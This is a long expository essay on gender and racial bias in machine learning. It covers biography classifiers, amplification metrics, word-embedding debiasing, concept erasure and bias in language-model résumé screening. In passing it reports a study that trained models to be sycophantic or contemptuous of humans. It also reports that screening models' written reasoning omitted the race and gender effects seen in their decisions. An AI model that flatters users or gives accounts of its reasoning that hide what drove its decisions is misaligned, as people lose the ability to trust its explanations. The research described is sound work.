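De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, looked for this pattern in 397,340 biographies they collected from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained three kinds of program to predict the occupation from the rest. A sentence about experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, for example, might point to a nurse. Recruiters could use such a program to search the web for candidates, though the experiment didn't involve any recruiting.

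In the test set, 14.6% of the surgeons' biographies were of women. The simplest program, which looked only at which words a biography contained, identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. That figure leaves out people the program mistook for surgeons, who would also appear on a recruiter's list. Across occupations, the women's identification rate minus the men's had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation. The program tended to miss women more often than men in mostly male jobs, and men more often than women in mostly female ones.

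To see how much of this came from explicit mentions of gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". The program changed its answer for 5.5% of the biographies. It had classed some female surgeons as professors or physicians, but correctly classed them as surgeons once their biographies said "he". It had also classed some male paralegals as attorneys, and corrected this once their biographies said "she".

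Deleting the names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same, but their correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74. The remaining text still contained proxies, features that carry information about group membership without naming the group. A separate program correctly guessed a person's gender from these trimmed biographies 68% of the time, where chance was 50%, and relied heavily on words such as "women" and "husband".

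### When output becomes new training data

Both mechanisms can operate in a single round, but a small effect can grow if one round's output becomes the next round's input. In the example with 20 women and 80 men, suppose the people found in each round are the only candidates in the next, and the hit rates stay the same. The share of women falls from 20% to 15.8% after one round, 5.6% after five and 1.4% after ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation over ten rounds, with the gap in hit rates widening as the imbalance grew, and the smaller group shrank further each time. This is a worst case, because no new candidates enter and nobody gets in by another route.

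The loop is more literal for language models, since the web text that developers collect increasingly includes text that earlier models wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, reproduced this loop on a small scale with the same set of biographies. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for a real biography, and computed a score that rises with the differences between women's and men's hit rates.

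In one version, a person wrote the first 30 or so words and word fragments of each biography, and the model completed it, writing roughly half of the text. The gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. The errors became more stereotyped, as the model increasingly missed male nurses and female professors. In another version, the model was given three human-written examples and wrote whole biographies. The score rose to 18.82 by the second round and then fell back to 13.45.

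The evidence is mixed for Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that bias grows before the usual signs of a failing model appear. When the model completed human openings, its score on a test of general knowledge also fell steadily, from 42% to 32%. When it wrote whole biographies, that score ended at 25%, about what random guessing among four answers would give, so the late fall in the gap may reflect a broken model rather than a fairer one. The measures of bias also moved in different directions. In the first version, the gap in hit rates rose, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over similar sentences without the stereotype ended slightly lower than it started (55.6% against 57.8%). Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

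Other experiments suggest that these loops often don't amplify a model's traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained models on the output of their predecessors. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated, and the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Small changes in the amount of data could turn a rise into a fall, and the models in which a trait did grow tended to stop making sense, including an optimistic one that ended up producing little but lucky emojis.

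The exception was preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one of them. When Roe and colleagues always favoured the latest model's answers over the original's and kept training the same model, the traits reliably grew. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. The experiment simulates a company that keeps updating a product to suit users who like its existing manner. However, none of the seven traits was a social bias, and restarting didn't protect Proskurina and colleagues' model, whose gap score still ended at about 18 or 19 when they began each round from an earlier version.

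The findings for images are also mixed. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) reports that replacing more and more real training images with generated ones did not consistently amplify bias. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) concludes that the outcome depends on the dataset, the kind of model and the quality of the generator. Training on generated data can therefore amplify bias, but it does not always do so.

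### When output changes what people believe

A loop can also run through people, who see a model's output, adjust their beliefs and then produce the next batch of text and decisions. The experiments by Guilbeault and colleagues, in which handling pictures of occupations made people's associations more gendered, support the claim that people adjust their beliefs. Kay, Matuszek and Munson had tested this earlier, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), by changing the proportions of men and women in search results. People's estimates of who does the job moved by about 7% on average. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, limited the effect of prior knowledge by using occupations that few participants would know, such as chandler and lapidary. At first participants tended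 to think that a man was more likely to do these jobs. That assumption weakened among those who saw results split evenly between men and women, but not among those who saw about 90% men.

Those experiments start with the skewed output, whereas Glickman and Sharot (2025) followed bias from people to a model and back in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They had a slight bias towards "sad", giving that answer about 53% of the time, and a model trained on their answers gave it about 65% of the time. This increase is consistent with a model choosing the likeliest answer, because a slight majority of "sad" labels can lead it to answer "sad" in every doubtful case. New participants who saw the model's judgments then became more likely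 to answer "sad", and the shift was larger than when people interacted with other people.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias, using Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men about 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants were more inclined to pick a white man as the likely financial manager. These are short-term effects in experiments, and in ordinary life people also learn about jobs from colleagues, family and the news. But they show that a model's output can strengthen the beliefs it supposedly reflects.

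### How much of the amplification is real

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalysed the original predictions for objects and found several faults in the measure that Zhao and colleagues introduced. One is that it doesn't account for groups of different sizes. The photographs showed about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men were about 71% of the people pictured. Men were only 56% of the people pictured with ovens, which means ovens were linked with women. The original measure treated ovens as linked with men because men were more than half of that group. When the model exaggerated the link with women, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

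The original measure also mixes up two kinds of error. In the training photographs, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, and in the model's labels 83% were. This could mean that the model saw keyboards wherever there was a man, or that it saw men wherever there was a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by comparing the labels with what each picture really showed:

group to trait: P(model says "keyboard" | man) − P(keyboard | man)

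trait to group: P(model says "man" | keyboard) − P(man | keyboard)

The measure reverses the sign when a group and a trait occur together less often than chance would predict, so a positive number always means a stronger link. The model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, so the amplification came entirely from its guesses about gender. A developer could remove that amplification by not having the model guess gender, which few uses require.

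The distinction changes the results of experiments. When Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in the photographs, the original measure nearly doubled, which made the model look more biased. The separate scores showed that gender now influenced the model's guesses about objects less, but the objects influenced its guesses about gender more.

Wang and Russakovsky found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, while the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for answering "man" until the totals matched, the overall amplification for objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues only reduced it to 0.021. So nearly all of the average amplification in that test came from a badly set cut-off, which is still a fault in the model and not in society, but an easy one to fix. Wang and Russakovsky also warn that amplification can vary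 a lot between equally accurate training runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training pictures for 62 occupations. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures were. At first, the generator seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 percentage points on average.

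But the prompts didn't mention gender, while about 60% of the training captions did, often because the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and only 10% in the generated ones, which looks like amplification. However, women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender.

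Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison progressively fairer:

| What they compared with the generated pictures | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| All captions naming the occupation, with those captions also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

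The last figure understates the generator's amplification, because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. For the captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. So some amplification remains, but most of the original figure came from the mismatch.

This supports the mirror argument as an account of how the model works, because the generator largely reproduces the matching pictures when given a caption like those it learned from. It is a weaker defence of what users see, because they type short prompts rather than captions from the training data. Someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time, although women are 25% of the engineers in the training data. Whether that counts as amplification depends on whether one compares the output with all the engineers in the training data or only with those whose captions resemble the prompt.

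### Whether "do not amplify" is a middle position

Both sides seem able to accept a rule against amplification, since defenders of the mirror argument want models to reflect their data accurately and supporters of correction want them at least not to make matters worse. The rule also seems to avoid the argument over how many women there should be in each job. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, presents the measure of amplification as one that doesn't assume equal shares. Removing amplification only reduces a bias to its level in the training data.

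The rule works best where each case has a right answer. If a photograph plainly shows a man cooking, a model that labels him a woman has made a mistake, regardless of anyone's views about who ought to cook. A model that labelled every photograph correctly would have no amplification, so accuracy and fairness don't conflict in these cases. When the picture is too blurred to tell, they do conflict. Matching the training data then means answering "man" for a third of the cooks at random, which makes the model wrong in 44% of cases, compared with 33% if it always answered "woman".

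Where there is no right answer, someone has to choose the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky showed this with a language model that fills in blanks, using sentences that linked an occupation with a pronoun. They kept the model's answers the same and changed only what they compared them with:

| Baseline | Amplification score, from occupation to pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
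| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| How often the words occur together in Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US employment figures for 2016 | −0.125 |

The same answers amplify bias by one standard and reduce it by another. Under the definition used here, the Wikipedia figure is the closest to the right baseline, because Wikipedia was part of the model's training data. Roos and colleagues object that researchers often say "amplification" after comparing a model with employment statistics, which can't show whether the model added to the bias in its training data. The remedy depends on where the bias came from, because an excess over the training data calls for changes to the model or its settings, while a skew already in the data calls for different data.

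Fixing the baseline at the training data makes the rule definite, but a model can then satisfy it just because its training data was already skewed. Suppose women are 30% of a country's lawyers, and two developers each build an image generator that shows women in 10% of its pictures of lawyers. The first generator amplified the bias, because women were 30% of the lawyers in its training pictures, but the second did not, because in its training pictures they were already 10%. Users see the same proportion of women from both. Anyone who thinks the second developer also did something wrong needs a reason other than amplification.

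The rule has the same gap when applied to predictions about crime. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It barely amplified the patterns in its data at almost every cut-off they tried. Yet at every realistic cut-off, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as high risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared. The records behind such predictions come largely from arrests, so a program that matches them can repeat past unfairness without adding to it.

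## Correcting the representation: what debiasing does and what it leaves behind

Preventing a model from amplifying bias can't make it less biased than its training data; for that, a developer has to change the data, the output or the representation. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the representation, using a method called hard debiasing, which later researchers tested, modified and criticised more than any other.

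### Hard debiasing in two dimensions

The method first computes a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "woman" and "man". It then neutralises words that ought to have no gender by removing the part of each word's vector that lies along that direction. It also equalises pairs such as "she" and "he" so that the two words differ only in gender.

Two invented dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. The first number in each vector measures gender, with positive values for female, and the second stands for everything else:

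she = (0.6, 0.8), he = (−0.8, 0.6), nurse = (0.28, 0.96)

All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is also their cosine:

nurse · she = 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.94

nurse · he = 0.28 × (−0.8) + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.35

Neutralising "nurse" sets its first number to zero, which gives (0, 0.96), and then rescales the vector to length 1, which gives (0, 1). "Nurse" now scores 0.8 with "she" and 0.6 with "he". A gap remains because "she" and "he" also differ in their second number, which neutralising "nurse" does not change.

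Equalising closes the gap by giving both pronouns the average of their second numbers, 0.7. Their first numbers become equal and opposite, with a size of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 to restore length 1. The results are (0.71, 0.70) for "she" and (−0.71, 0.70) for "he", so "nurse" scores 0.70 with both.

In the real embedding, "babysit" lies much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and equalising the two nouns removes that difference. It also removes differences that some programs depend on. For example, only "grandfather" is also a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule, so a program should assign "to grandfather a regulation" a much higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation".

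For such cases Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing, which looks for a single transformation T of all the vectors that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term grows when the transformation changes how similar words are to each other, and the second grows when neutral words still point partly along the gender direction. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A very large λ removes the gender direction from every neutral word, as hard debiasing does. With λ set to 0.2, the value used in the experiments, soft debiasing removed less of the stereotyping than hard debiasing did.

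### Who decides which words are neutral

The algorithm needs human judgment to separate words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", from words that should not, such as "brother". Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband", reviewed the results by hand, and kept 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377. They then trained a classifier on this list to label the other words in the embedding, which brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific words out of 3 million. They treated the rest as neutral.

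They call the choice of words for the list subjective and say that developers should ideally adapt it to each use. "Rabbi" is a hard case because some Jewish congregations have female rabbis and others don't. "Nursing" is another because it can mean a profession open to everyone or breastfeeding, which is not. Any occupation left off the list must end up equally close to "she" and "he", whatever the gender makeup of its workforce.

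The method worked well by their own tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before hard debiasing, and 6% after. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and it still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. Scores on two standard tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

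The fall in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence than it looks. The program generates the analogies from the difference between "she" and "he", which is close to the direction that the algorithm has removed from nearly every word. Some improvement was therefore almost guaranteed, and the test could not show whether the algorithm had removed gender from the embedding or had removed only that direction.

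### Words keep their old neighbours

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other. Before debiasing, the five occupations closest to "softball" rather than "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, those three occupations dropped out of the top five, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved in. The researchers called this result promising but had no general way to measure the effect.

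In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that leaned most towards women in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards men, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard program to sort the debiased vectors into two groups by similarity, without using any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

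They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and used it to predict which way 4,000 others had leaned before debiasing. It was right 88.9% of the time on the debiased vectors and 98.3% on the originals, where random guessing would give 50%. A rival method did worse on this test, with the classifier right for 96.5% of the words. That method gathers gender into one number of each vector during training so that developers can drop it afterwards.

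Removing the gender direction barely changes how similar most words are. That direction contributes only the product of two words' gender components to their dot product. For occupations, the component averaged 0.08 in magnitude, which gives a product of 0.0064 for two average occupations. Even if two words each had a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction and 0.5 with each other, neutralising both would lower their similarity only to about 0.45. Gender can account for most of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" because the two words have so little else in common.

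After debiasing, "nurse" still has "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours, and each is a proxy for gender. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the real danger comes from these associations, not from the analogies, which they call "party tricks". A program that learns from past hiring decisions to favour some male-leaning words can extend that preference to others, even if none of the words is closer to "he" than to "she".

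If a developer lists "John" and "Mary" as a pair to equalise, a neutral term such as "computer programmer" will be equally close to both. But Gonen and Goldberg found that, in the debiased embedding, a group of men's names including "Paul" still lay closer to career words, and a group of women's names including "Amy" lay closer to family words. The search engine that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined in 2016 could therefore still favour Paul's page over Amy's in a search for a programmer.

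These tests overstate the problem somewhat. They use the words most strongly associated with one gender, and the female list still included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which belong together because of their meanings. George, Chew and Needell point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that nobody knows how scattered such words ought to be, because a word's ordinary meaning can partly predict the stereotype attached to it. A classifier might do better than chance even on a perfectly fair embedding.

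They propose to correct the word counts before an embedding learns from them. Suppose a body of text refers to male engineers twice as often as to female ones, and calls the men handsome three times as often. If p is how often it calls a female engineer handsome, the average over all engineers is

(2/3) × 3p + (1/3) × p = 7p/3

With equal numbers of men and women it would be 2p, so the method multiplies the count for "engineer" and "handsome" by 6/7. This weakens the link between two words that share a stereotype, even in sentences that mention no gender. The method reduced some, but not all, of the indirect stereotypes tested, with a small loss in embedding quality.

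### A debiased embedding can make a classifier less fair

Whether leftover proxies matter depends on how a program uses them. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested this on the web biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. This was a harder test of Bolukbasi's own method. The team trained programs to predict occupations from the biographies, changing only the embedding or the text. They measured unfairness as the gap between women's and men's hit rates, averaged over the occupations. They also checked how well a separate classifier could guess a person's gender from each program's internal representation.

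| Version | Accuracy | Gap between women and men (percentage points) | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Names and pronouns deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the program less accurate and less fair because it leaves gendered words such as "he" and "she" unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original embedding their small, irregular gender associations obscure the clear signal from the gendered words. Hard debiasing removes those associations, so the program can detect the person's gender more easily and use it to predict the occupation.

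Strong debiasing neutralises every word, including "he" and "she", which end up with the same vector. This cut the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Neutralising and equalising were both necessary. When Prost and colleagues removed the gender direction from every word but did not equalise the pairs, the gap rose to 10.3 points, and when they only equalised the pairs, it fell to 8.0.

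Whether debiasing helps depends on what the embedding is used for. An embedding has to keep "mother" distinct from "father" to complete analogies, but a program that predicts occupations doesn't need that distinction, and keeping it did harm.

### Measurements inside a model and measurements of its decisions

Prost and colleagues' result would matter less if developers could spot such failures by inspecting the embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of models to test this for *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They made embeddings less biased or deliberately more biased, scored each with the Word Embedding Association Test, and then measured bias in the programs built on it. These programs either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program of the second kind might do worse on "The nurse treated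 the farmer because she was screaming" than on the same sentence with "he".

The two measures rose and fell together in a few conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a good score on the embedding can give researchers a false sense of security, and recommend testing each application directly.

Part of the mismatch came from the words used to score the embeddings. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when an embedding scored zero for bias, the pronoun program's accuracy was about 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one kind of sentence.

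Tests of language models from the same period gave similar results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models and found that some internal measures tracked bias in occupation prediction closely and others less closely. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reported that one internal measure correlated strongly with bias in applications, but that the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the measure was computed on a different dataset. An internal score can therefore be informative about a task if it is computed on very similar material, but a developer who has such material could usually test the task itself.

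Recent models can also associate a group with high status without favoring it in decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose files differed only in how the name appeared. Gemini 3.6 Flash had given elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet the surname had almost no effect on its scores. For five of the eight models, any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less certain and showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

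Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, though eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link. The test was also based on the models' answers, not their internal representations.

The weak link between associations and decisions undermines claims on both sides of the dispute, both that debiasing an embedding will make hiring fairer and that a biased embedding shows hiring to be unfair. It also limits what we can conclude from Gonen and Goldberg's clusters, which were also measured inside the model. The clusters show that a program could pick up gender from debiased vectors, but showing that a program actually does so requires a test like Prost and colleagues'.

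### Erasing a concept from a language model

Research on language models has continued the 2016 project under the name "concept erasure." It aims to change a model's representations so that a separate program, called a probe, can no longer recover an attribute such as gender. One widely used method, LEACE, makes the average representation the same for both groups. Another, INLP, repeatedly trains a simple classifier to guess the attribute and removes the direction the classifier used.

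Two groups with the same average can still be told apart. If half of women scored −1 on some axis, half scored 1, and all men scored 0, both groups would average 0, but a program that checked for scores near 0 would separate them perfectly. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how much information about three attributes, including gender, remained in 13 language models after debiasing. A more flexible probe beat always guessing the most common answer by an average of 18 percentage points after LEACE and 14 after INLP.

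Their own method trains flexible probes and shifts each representation in whatever direction makes the probe less certain. To avoid damaging other information, it keeps each shift close to the ways representations of ordinary text vary. They tested it on biographies like those above and measured how much less accurately the person's profession could be predicted afterward. When they allowed that accuracy to fall by at most 1 point, the method reduced the probe to chance on gender in 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, it did so in 12.

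No method can hide gender completely and also keep everything a representation contains about profession, because the two are linked. Most of the surgeons in these biographies are men, so anyone who knows only that a person is a surgeon can guess "man" and be right about 85% of the time.

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) has two parts. One strips gender from a representation. The other has to rebuild the original from the stripped version and the person's gender, which forces the first part to keep whatever else the original contained. The paper proves that the method would erase an attribute completely and keep everything else if both parts met their goals exactly and everything else were unrelated to the attribute. On the biographies, with representations from the older model BERT, a probe guessed gender correctly about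 56% of the time, roughly chance, while a classifier still predicted profession with 74% accuracy. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was about 61% at the same level of erasure. Simai and colleagues write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and that too little of it can give a false sense of protection.

Erasing a probe's signal can also leave stereotypes in the output. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for INLP on BERT from two tests of how often a model prefers stereotyped sentences, where the ideal score is 50. For gender, INLP improved the score on one test from 58 to 51 but worsened it on the other from 60 to 67, so a developer who ran only the first test would have reported a success. For race, INLP worsened the score on the first test from 58 to 68.

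Most erasure methods also require a group label for each person in the training data, and companies often lack these labels or may not collect them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, instead used what people write about themselves. The task was to predict whether readers of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find an answer helpful. The method removes the directions in which representations of answers vary together with representations of their writers' profiles. In some tests this left smaller differences between groups than erasure with explicit labels did, though predictions were sometimes less accurate. A profile may also mention a degree in linguistics, so the method can remove signs of expertise along with signs of gender or nationality.

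### Editing a model while it screens résumés

Erasure studies mostly measure what a probe can recover. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether editing a model changes whom it would interview. They gave language models real résumés with names suggesting that the applicant was Black or white and male or female, and added instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setup, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

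The gaps returned when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. Adding a description of Meta's company culture widened the racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model, from 2% to 11%. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12%, and the gaps always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

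Karvonen and Marks then edited the representations in four open models. For each attribute, they found the direction u that separates the average representations of the two groups, and b, the midpoint between the groups along it. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each representation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If one group averaged 3 along that direction and the other 1, the edit would move every applicant to 2. Hard debiasing would move them all to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. In the researchers' tests, setting the value to zero left some models unable to give a valid answer.

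The edit brought the gaps below 2.5% in every condition, and typically below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by amounts ranging from 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also worked on a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or from a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit mostly removed this preference, even though the researchers had computed the race direction from other texts that mentioned no colleges. Hard debiasing was less effective with words like "receptionist". However, the test covered only one kind of proxy, two racial groups and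 two genders, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description.

Proxies are also a problem in unedited models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, changing details such as languages and hobbies. Language models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed alone, and gender from hobbies and activities. The models favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men.

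The direction of the bias therefore varies with the setting. Racial bias also reversed between model generations in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications each. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, whereas the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment clearly preferred them.

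This is a problem for the mirror argument, since a model that favours Black applicants does not reproduce that discrimination. Nobody has established where the newer bias comes from. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity in Meta's description, but the bias persisted when they deleted it. Their edit to the model's representations still reduced the gap, so a remedy can work even when the source of the bias is unknown.

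### Hidden and visible bias

The correction argument's second premise is that correction works without an unacceptable loss of performance. The evidence supports this for particular decisions that have been tested, such as strong debiasing for biographies or internal editing for résumés. It does not show that a developer can clean a representation once and then use it safely for anything. Editing the model while it runs also limits the loss, because a company can apply the edit to hiring and leave the model unchanged for other work. A loss of 3.7 points on general knowledge may matter little for screening résumés but a good deal for answering medical questions. Some researchers also object that removing gender or race prevents a system from detecting discrimination that it should detect, and they would rather correct how the system behaves.

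If debiasing mostly hides the bias, as Gonen and Goldberg argue, it could be worse than doing nothing. In the original embedding, anyone can compare "nurse" with "she" and "he" and see a reason for caution. After hard debiasing, that comparison shows no difference, but the proxies for gender remain. A developer who relied on the comparison would have approved the embedding that widened the gap measured by Prost and colleagues from 9.1 to 11.9 points.

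Hiding a bias does this damage only if people take low measured bias as proof of fairness. Where the visible association is itself the harm, as when a program completes an analogy with "nurse" for every woman, removing it helps even if the clusters remain. For decisions about people, the developer or deployer also needs to test the decisions under conditions close to the real ones. In Karvonen and Marks' simple set-up, models with anti-bias instructions appeared almost free of bias, but adding a few paragraphs about the employer brought the bias back.

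## Correcting behaviour instead: the argument that awareness is better than blindness

In the 2016 draft of their work on word embeddings, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position, that a developer can leave the representation alone and govern the system's behaviour instead. They treat an AI system as perception followed by action. In their view, debiasing alters the perception, which leaves the system with an incomplete picture of the world and no guidance on how to act.

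### Reasons to leave the representation alone

A word embedding learns stereotypes through the same process as other meanings, which places "rose" near pleasant words and "engineer" near "he". The draft therefore concludes that "Bias is identical to meaning" and that debiasing a representation necessarily damages its meaning and accuracy. This conclusion relies on the broad sense of "bias", which covers any regularity. An embedding without regularities would be useless, but it doesn't follow that removing one of them does noticeable harm. The draft partly concedes this when it adds that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought".

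Later experiments also count against the claim that debiasing necessarily loses meaning. Strong debiasing barely affected the accuracy of the program that predicts occupations. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) tested a method that shrinks the directions associated with gender instead of deleting them, using older language models such as BERT. If the gendered words have an average squared component of s along one of these directions, the method multiplies every vector's component there by 1/(1 + s). A direction with s = 3 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one with s = 0.25 to four fifths. The models' scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, held up. Building the same correction into every layer of BERT and continuing training could reduce bias further, but it made the model less accurate. How much is lost therefore depends on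 the method, though a set of tests can miss a loss of meaning that its questions don't cover.

The draft also argues that people keep revising what they count as prejudice, and that cultures differ. Psychologists have found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and Caliskan and colleagues found the same pattern in an embedding. They ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide. Someone must also answer these questions to write a rule about behaviour, but a company can rewrite the rule when opinion changes, whereas copies of a debiased embedding may already be in other people's products.

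An association can also be harmful in one task and essential in another. A program that judges job applicants shouldn't rely on the link between "nurse" and "she", but a researcher who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs that link as evidence. This is the most convincing of the three reasons because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. However, it is only an objection to distributing a debiased embedding without the original. A developer who has both can use the debiased version for hiring and the original for historical research.

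The draft's alternative is modelled on people. Someone can absorb a stereotype from everyday language, learn separately that prejudice is wrong, and act on the second lesson. The draft cites a laboratory study in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively they behaved. It also includes a counterexample: the associations in language match a known case of discrimination by employers, so explicit beliefs don't always override stereotypes.

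Bryson (2017), in *FAQ for our Semantics paper*, describes how a program might work in the same way. It would use the embedding as implicit memory, to understand language and draft sentences, and then filter the drafts through explicit rules that people could inspect. In her example, a filter catches the sentence "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot" and changes "his" to "their". The corrected sentence still describes the typical programmer as wearing a tie, so the example also shows that a filter for pronouns can miss other gendered details.

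The draft advises developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible. This fits awkwardly with its other recommendations, because choosing the text changes what a system perceives, just as debiasing does.

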